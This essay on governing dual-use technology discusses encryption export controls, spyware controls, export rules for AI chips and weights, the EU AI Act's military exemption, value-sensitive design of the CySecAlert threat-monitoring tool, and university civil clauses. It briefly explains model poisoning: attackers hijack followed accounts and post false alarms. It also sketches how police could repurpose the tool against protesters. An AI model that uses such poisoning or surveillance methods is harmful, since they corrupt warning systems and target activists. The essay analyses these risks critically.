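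The sequence of events fits this argument but does not show that the export rules caused the surveillance. Social media companies had a commercial reason to keep data readable, since they used it to sell advertising. Export law after 2000 did not stop them from adding end-to-end encryption. The exemption also covered mass-market products other than communication services, and the January 2000 rules allowed companies to export strong encryption to most non-government customers. Software companies had lobbied for these changes because foreign competitors were selling products that American firms could not.

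The researchers are also inconsistent about the cause. In one passage they write that the NSA benefited from the export restrictions, but in the abstract they attribute the effect to their relaxation. The same exemptions later let companies distribute end-to-end encryption to a huge international public, which made the NSA's work harder. If the same policy was followed by both easier and harder surveillance, other factors must explain much of the difference.

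The study relies mainly on published research and, for the NSA programmes, on journalism about the Snowden documents. It calls its comparison exploratory, meaning it looks for possible causes. To test the causal claim, historians would need records showing whether officials in the late 1990s expected the exemptions to help intelligence collection, or a comparison with countries that relaxed their controls at other times. The present evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the agencies found other ways to get data when export controls and key escrow stopped being practical.

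### Spyware and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their export controls, which also cover encryption. In 2013 they added controls related to intrusion software, which bypasses a computer's defences to extract data. Riebe and colleagues explain in the 2026 handbook chapter that these controls apply to the systems used to create, deliver or operate such software. The EU adopted similar rules, and its member states are supposed to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk of internal repression.

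Security researchers objected that the definitions were vague and could cover their own tools. A tester may need to break into a hospital's network using the same techniques as a spy to find out whether it is safe. Researchers also send details of newly found flaws across borders so that companies can fix them. The Wassenaar members exempted some products, such as debuggers, and in 2017 they exempted technical exchanges for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

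Controls also need enforcement. The Turkish government used the German spyware FinFisher in 2016 and 2017, although Germany had not approved its export. Munich prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers in 2023, but convictions could not undo the surveillance.

### Which AI do export rules cover?

Riebe and colleagues write that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not yet cover AI. This is true in that its lists have no general category for AI models, but they have long included neural network chips and "neural computers", and the munitions list covers software specially designed for weapons. A program that guides a drone to its target can therefore need a licence as weapons software, while a general language model is not listed.

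The United States has gone further on its own. Since October 2022 it has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. In January 2025 the Commerce Department also issued a rule to control the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some very large AI models. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. In May 2025 the next administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

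The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 mostly follows the international lists, but the EU added some advanced computing chips and quantum computers in 2025. Governments can also require a licence for unlisted items, including AI software, if the exporter learns that the items are for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A similar provision covers surveillance technology intended for repression. Both provisions depend on someone knowing how the buyer plans to use the items.

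Chips are easier to control than models because they have to be manufactured and shipped. Anyone can copy published weights in minutes, and a foreign customer can use a model over the internet without receiving a copy. The Wassenaar Arrangement is also slow to respond to changes in how technology spreads because, like the CCW, it decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block decisions.

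### The EU AI Act and its military exemption

The handbook chapter presents the EU's AI Act as a model for other governments, but its description relies on 2023 sources that predate the final text. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, for example in hiring and policing. It has separate rules for general-purpose models.

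Riebe and colleagues list model evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports to the Commission among the safeguards for high-risk systems. The Act places these duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones. The chapter's figure for the lowest tier of fines is also out of date. That tier is now €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, not 1.5%, while the highest is still €35 million or 7%.

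The chapter's account leaves out Article 2(3), the Act's most important provision for dual-use AI. It exempts AI systems that are used or sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private company. The Act therefore applies to the face search program from the first section if a police force uses it to identify suspects, but not if an army uses a version made only for targeting. A supplier who sells the same program for both purposes has to comply for the civilian use.

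The Act also regulates only what companies sell and use in the EU, so it does not in itself stop a European company from selling abroad a system that it could not legally sell at home. Export controls may prevent such a sale, but only if the system is on a control list or a provision on unlisted items applies.

### What education and professional norms cannot enforce

Riebe concludes from her cases of autonomous weapons and encryption that trade controls can hardly contain a technology once it is in wide commercial use. She therefore also wants education, professional commitments and industry norms. Private companies are central to both cases because they make weapons and carry encrypted messages, and they make many decisions before an export official sees a product.

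Education and professional norms can influence work that yields no product to license. A student who learns to recognise misuse may choose a different research question, and engineers with a shared professional code may find it easier to refuse a project together. But a code binds only the people who accept it. It gives nobody the right to inspect a weapon and cannot stop a competitor or a foreign ministry from doing the work instead. Companies can also withdraw their own promises. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but the pledge was never law, so no regulator could stop the company from removing it from its principles in February 2025.

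## How can researchers and developers assess their own work?

In her work on design, Riebe examines whether developers can make misuse less likely through decisions such as what data a program collects and who can run it. Her main case is software that searches public posts for signs of a cyberattack. TU Darmstadt also has a civil clause, under which researchers judge a project by its aims, funding and publication terms.

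### Early warnings from public posts

Computer Emergency Response Teams (CERTs) monitor, warn of and respond to cybersecurity incidents. Thirteen of them serve Germany's 16 states, and another serves the federal administration. For a 2021 study, Riebe, Marc-André Kaufhold and Reuter interviewed 15 representatives of state CERTs and analysed 25 documents. The teams lacked money, staff and time, and had little software for monitoring public sources automatically. The researchers recommended automating part of the monitoring while protecting privacy.

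Security experts sometimes discuss a software flaw on social media before it appears in an official database. An OSINT tool that collects their posts could help a CERT warn a hospital in time. But an operator could also use the tool for surveillance by collecting posts from activists or journalists instead. The tool is therefore dual-use under the benefit-or-harm definition.

Riebe applies Value Sensitive Design to this problem. The method treats a value as anything a person or group considers important in life. It has three steps, which designers can repeat and combine:

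- **Conceptual:** they identify the people who will use the system or feel its effects, and the values at stake for each group.
- **Empirical:** they check these assumptions with interviews, surveys and similar methods.
- **Technical:** they look for design features that support the values.

A value conflict arises when two values call for incompatible designs and neither clearly outranks the other.

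### Whose values did the researchers hear?

In the conceptual step, Riebe, Julian Bäumler and their co-authors identified six groups: CERT staff, the developers, people who post about threats, the authorities and companies that CERTs advise, citizens who receive general warnings, and other potential users, such as the police. Including the last group shows that the researchers expected from the start that the software might pass to a different operator.

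They also reviewed 73 technical papers on OSINT tools for cybersecurity. Only 11 considered ethical, legal or social effects, and even that count overstates the attention paid to them, because some of the 11 argued that using only public data avoids ethical problems altogether. Four of the 11 came from one group of researchers, who studied how to identify employees likely to harm their own organisation and discussed the dangers of profiling them.

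For the empirical step, the researchers held nine interviews and a focus group with seven members of CYWARN, the research project that was developing the software. Five of the interviewees worked for CERTs and three for other potential users, including a humanitarian organisation. Only one represented the people whose posts the software would collect.

The researchers found ten values in the transcripts. Accuracy came up in 69 passages, security in 68 and efficiency in 67, but privacy in only 25. Because so few participants came from outside the project or its likely users, we can learn little from these counts about how much privacy matters to the public. The researchers acknowledge this gap and recommend more interviews and a survey of citizens.

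They also found eight conflicts between values. For example, automated monitoring saves time, but a CERT employee said the law forbids some teams to do it. Accuracy can conflict with trust because a source with a good reputation may still publish nonsense, and a program that scores only the source would pass it on.

### One conflict and its possible designs

The interviewee from civil society wanted the software to be open source as far as possible and wanted outsiders to help develop it. The developers worried about "model poisoning", in which an attacker feeds a program misleading data so that it learns the wrong patterns. For example, an attacker who knows which accounts a warning system learns from could take over a few of them and post false alarms, which could teach the system to ignore real ones.

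Publishing everything about the system would let the public check what it collects but would also help attackers. If the developers published nothing, the public would have to trust them. As a compromise, they could release the code and withhold the training data and the list of accounts, but outsiders then could not check whose posts the system reads. The researchers suggest another compromise, in which a committee of stakeholders reviews the algorithms.

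A committee could inspect the account list without revealing it to attackers. But its value would depend on its members. If it had the same make-up as the interview sample, one person would represent everyone under observation. The committee would also need the power to demand changes, which the proposal does not specify.

Publishing the code has a second drawback, separate from this conflict. It lets citizens inspect the system, but it also gives a working copy to anyone who wants to watch a different group of people.

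### Would the public accept it?

In September 2021, Riebe, Biselli and colleagues surveyed 1,093 people for *Privacy Concerns and Acceptance Factors of OSINT for Cybersecurity* (2023), selected by a survey company to match the German population in age, gender, education, income and region. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how each factor relates to acceptance when the others stay the same.

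| Factor | Change in acceptance for each extra point |
|---|---|
| Perceived need for OSINT | +0.63 |
| Perceived cyber threat | +0.05 |
| Privacy concern | −0.06 |
| Privacy behaviour, such as encrypting emails | +0.02 (not statistically significant) |

The model accounts for 63% of the variation in acceptance, but this is less impressive because perceived need, by far the strongest predictor, is close in meaning to acceptance. Someone who thinks the authorities need OSINT to prevent crime will probably accept the police using it against criminals. The researchers call this result unsurprising. Many people also chose the neutral answer, perhaps because they had never thought about the subject.

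In a second, exploratory model, the researchers added awareness, or how much people knew about the existence and use of OSINT. Awareness changed only the relation between privacy concern and acceptance. According to the model's coefficients, each extra point of privacy concern changes acceptance by about 0.14 − 0.06*a*, where *a* is the person's awareness score. At *a* = 2 the change is +0.02, so concern makes almost no difference. At *a* = 4 it is −0.10, so better-informed people accept OSINT less the more they worry about privacy.

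People who knew more about OSINT accepted it more if they had few privacy concerns, but knowledge made little difference among those with strong concerns. The researchers conclude that authorities should be open about such systems. There are good reasons for openness, but the survey does not show that it would make people more accepting. It measured what people already knew, not how they respond to new information, and the second model explained only 2 percentage points more of the variation than the first.

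Public acceptance is also a poor measure of safety. People can approve of a system without knowing how another operator might use it, and most of the questions were about public authorities.

### Following 170 accounts

*CySecAlert* (Riebe, Wirth and colleagues, 2021) describes the technical step, a program that warns CERTs of new threats. The program collects posts from selected accounts on Twitter (now X), discards irrelevant ones and groups the rest by similarity of wording. When a group has enough posts (five in the final test), the program alerts the operator. It drops posts from their groups after 14 days.

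The researchers took their list of 170 leading security experts from blogs. These accounts published about 350,000 English posts, including reposts, in 19 months. A keyword search would reach far more people, but in spring 2020, for example, a search for "virus" would have returned many posts about COVID-19 from people with no connection to cybersecurity. Following only the listed experts means the program can miss a flaw that someone else discovers and none of them mention.

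CySecAlert learns to recognise relevant posts from examples that a person has labelled. It uses uncertainty sampling, which means that it selects the post whose classification is least certain, updates its model once a person has labelled that post, and repeats the process. Choosing posts at random wastes effort, because many resemble posts that the program already classifies correctly. The program reached its best performance after about 600 of the roughly 6,000 posts in each data set had been labelled. With random selection, even 1,000 labels gave worse results than 300 chosen by uncertainty.

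The researchers present both techniques as ways to minimise data. A short list of accounts reduces the data the program collects, but uncertainty sampling mainly reduces the number of posts that people have to read and label. The program must download posts before it can compare them and find the most uncertain one.

The team tested the complete system on posts from two periods:

| | December 2019 | 1–14 May 2020 |
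|---|---|---|
| Relevant events detected | 90.48% | 93.88% |
| Share of alerts that were false | 5% | 14.81% |

"Relevant events" here means events the 170 experts posted about in those weeks, so the figures don't show how many attacks the experts missed. The tests also seem to include the 600 posts the program had learned from, which would make the results look slightly better. Even so, the results suggest that a short list of well-informed people can supply useful warnings.

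It is less clear whether the earlier steps shaped the program. The team built it with posts from 2019 and 2020 and published it in 2021, but the survey took place only in September 2021. The interview study came out even later and cites CySecAlert as existing work. The steps of Value Sensitive Design can happen in any order, but the program is better evidence that a data-saving design can work than that the interviews led to one.

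In a follow-up study, *‘We Do Not Have the Capacity to Monitor All Media’*, Kaufhold, Riebe and colleagues (2024) worked with CERT staff on a dashboard for monitoring cyber threats. From 2021 to 2023, they held three rounds of interviews, design workshops and walkthroughs, in which people go through typical tasks step by step. This gave the intended users a larger part in the design. The resulting recommendations cover topics such as assessing information, customising displays and sending warnings.

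### What if someone else runs the program?

None of these design choices would stop a different operator from misusing CySecAlert. An operator can change the list of accounts without redesigning the program. A police force could enter the names of 170 protest organisers and label a few hundred posts about demonstrations. It would then receive an alert whenever several organisers discussed the same event.

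The features that help CERTs would also help this police force. The researchers praise the program for adapting quickly and needing few labels. They estimated that an ordinary computer could keep up with about 8,000 accounts, so the limit of 170 is the team's choice rather than a technical constraint. They also promised to publish the code and the labelled posts.

Data minimisation still protects people from an operator who means well but collects too much. To make misuse by others harder, the developers could run the program as a service for approved CERTs, keep a record of every change to the account list and let an outside body inspect it. They would then have to keep the code private or accept that others can remove the safeguards. Users would also have to trust whoever ran the service.

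### Eight questions at TU Darmstadt

Value Sensitive Design helps a team improve a product, but it does not address whether a university should take on the project. In the 1980s the German peace movement popularised civil clauses as an answer to this question. Riebe and colleagues report that 76 German universities have one. TU Darmstadt had already committed in 1973 to avoiding military funding, and its senate adopted the present clause in 2012. Under this clause, research, teaching and studies "exclusively pursue peaceful goals and serve civilian purposes".

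Many universities only issued a declaration. In 2014, Darmstadt added a procedure in which researchers answer eight questions about their project. If the project raises concerns, the ethics committee votes on a recommendation to the university administration.

Imagine a team that is developing AI software for drones that search collapsed buildings for survivors. A drone manufacturer that also supplies the German army pays most of the costs. The team might answer as follows:

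| Question (shortened) | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Is this basic research? | No, the team wants a working product. |
| 2. Is the intent peaceful? | Yes, the aim is to rescue people. |
| 3. Does the project serve a civilian purpose? | Yes. |
| 4. If military use is possible, does the project have purposes beyond protection, supply, intelligence or immediate defence? | The team plans none, but an army could use the software to find people to attack. |
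| 5. Does the design give these uses a peaceful intent? | Partly. The team could leave out a function that tracks moving people. |
| 6. Is the funder military, close to the military or a supplier to it? | Yes. |
| 7. Could the team become dependent on the funder? | Yes, the company pays two of its three researchers. |
| 8. Could military secrecy delay or prevent publication? | Yes, the contract allows it. |

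The team would have good reason to consult the ethics committee, which might recommend a second funder, a contract without the secrecy clause, or a design that cannot follow moving people.

Suppose a relief agency pays for the same software and lets the team publish everything. The last three concerns disappear, but the drones can do the same things as before. An army could obtain the software more easily, because it would be public. The funding questions help protect the university's independence and the openness of its research, but they are a poor way to judge what a technology can do.

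The clause is also a weak safeguard against civilian misuse. CySecAlert would raise few concerns on the questionnaire because a civilian ministry funded the project and the team published its work. Police surveillance of protesters is not a military use, and none of the eight questions mentions privacy or surveillance, although the ones about peaceful intent might prompt a researcher to consider this risk.

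### The dispute over civil clauses

Critics object that civil clauses cost universities research money and restrict academic freedom. They also doubt that anyone can separate civilian from military research when knowledge moves between them. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some have argued that the clauses make it harder to equip Germany's armed forces, and have called for reforming or abolishing them.

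Riebe and colleagues reply that the clauses do not prevent all military-related research. They think the questions encourage discussion and limit the influence of arms companies and secrecy agreements. This fairly describes Darmstadt's procedure, which leaves room for judgement. It fits the clause itself less well, since a researcher who reads only the clause could reasonably conclude from the word "exclusively" that the university bans military projects.

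Some governments have acted against such restrictions. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that forbids its universities to limit research to civilian use, and opponents challenged it in the state's constitutional court in 2025. The law does not apply to Darmstadt, which is in Hesse. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, reserves its ordinary projects for civilian applications. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception that would let the programme's fund for start-ups also support defence technology.

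The argument also extends to technology assessment. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Weber and Bresinsky argue that probably every field of knowledge has some military use, so a scholar who avoided all such research could hardly do science. They want assessors to study the effects of weapons without helping to develop them. For a 2026 journal issue on future warfare, they had expected some authors to demand a civil clause for technology assessment and others to call for support of European defence, but they received neither.

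Their argument succeeds against a ban on everything an army could use, but Darmstadt's questions are narrower. A university can refuse a secret contract with an arms company and still do mathematics.

Philippi (2026), in *Technikfolgenabschätzung in der ,Zeitenwende‘*, identifies a more serious limit. Research institutions introduced civil clauses when military applications depended heavily on their work, as in nuclear physics. Today, companies such as Alphabet and OpenAI do their own research, and developers can combine widely available components in new ways. If Darmstadt turned down the drone project, the manufacturer could hire engineers and continue.

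### The price of responsibility

The EU has promoted assessment during research under the name "responsible research and innovation". Researchers and the public are supposed to respond to each other's views on whether an innovation is acceptable, sustainable and desirable. Riebe and colleagues link this to the precautionary principle. Developers are well placed to apply it because they know things that lawmakers and managers may not, such as what else a model could do with the same data.

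Developers have limited freedom to act on this knowledge. Riebe and colleagues cite research by Jan Gogoll and others, who found that law and business decisions settle most ethical questions before developers start work. They may still choose the AI model or the database. Many software teams now work in short cycles of building and testing, so they can regularly reconsider such choices. But requirements like privacy are hard to measure, and a team under pressure can easily postpone them.

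Responsible research therefore makes scientists answerable for security problems they only partly control. They need time and training to imagine misuse, and may have to give up funding or publications because of what they find. Their findings can also be dangerous. Philippi gives the example of Herman Kahn, whose studies of nuclear war showed how terrible it would be but also contributed to a theory of escalation that military strategists still use. Similarly, a detailed report on how to use CySecAlert against protesters could serve as instructions.

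The effort of an assessment is easier to justify when the results can change the project. Someone has to act on a completed questionnaire, for example by removing a drone's tracking function, renegotiating the contract or turning the project down. At Darmstadt, the ethics committee can recommend such steps, but the university administration decides, and neither can recall code that a team has already published.
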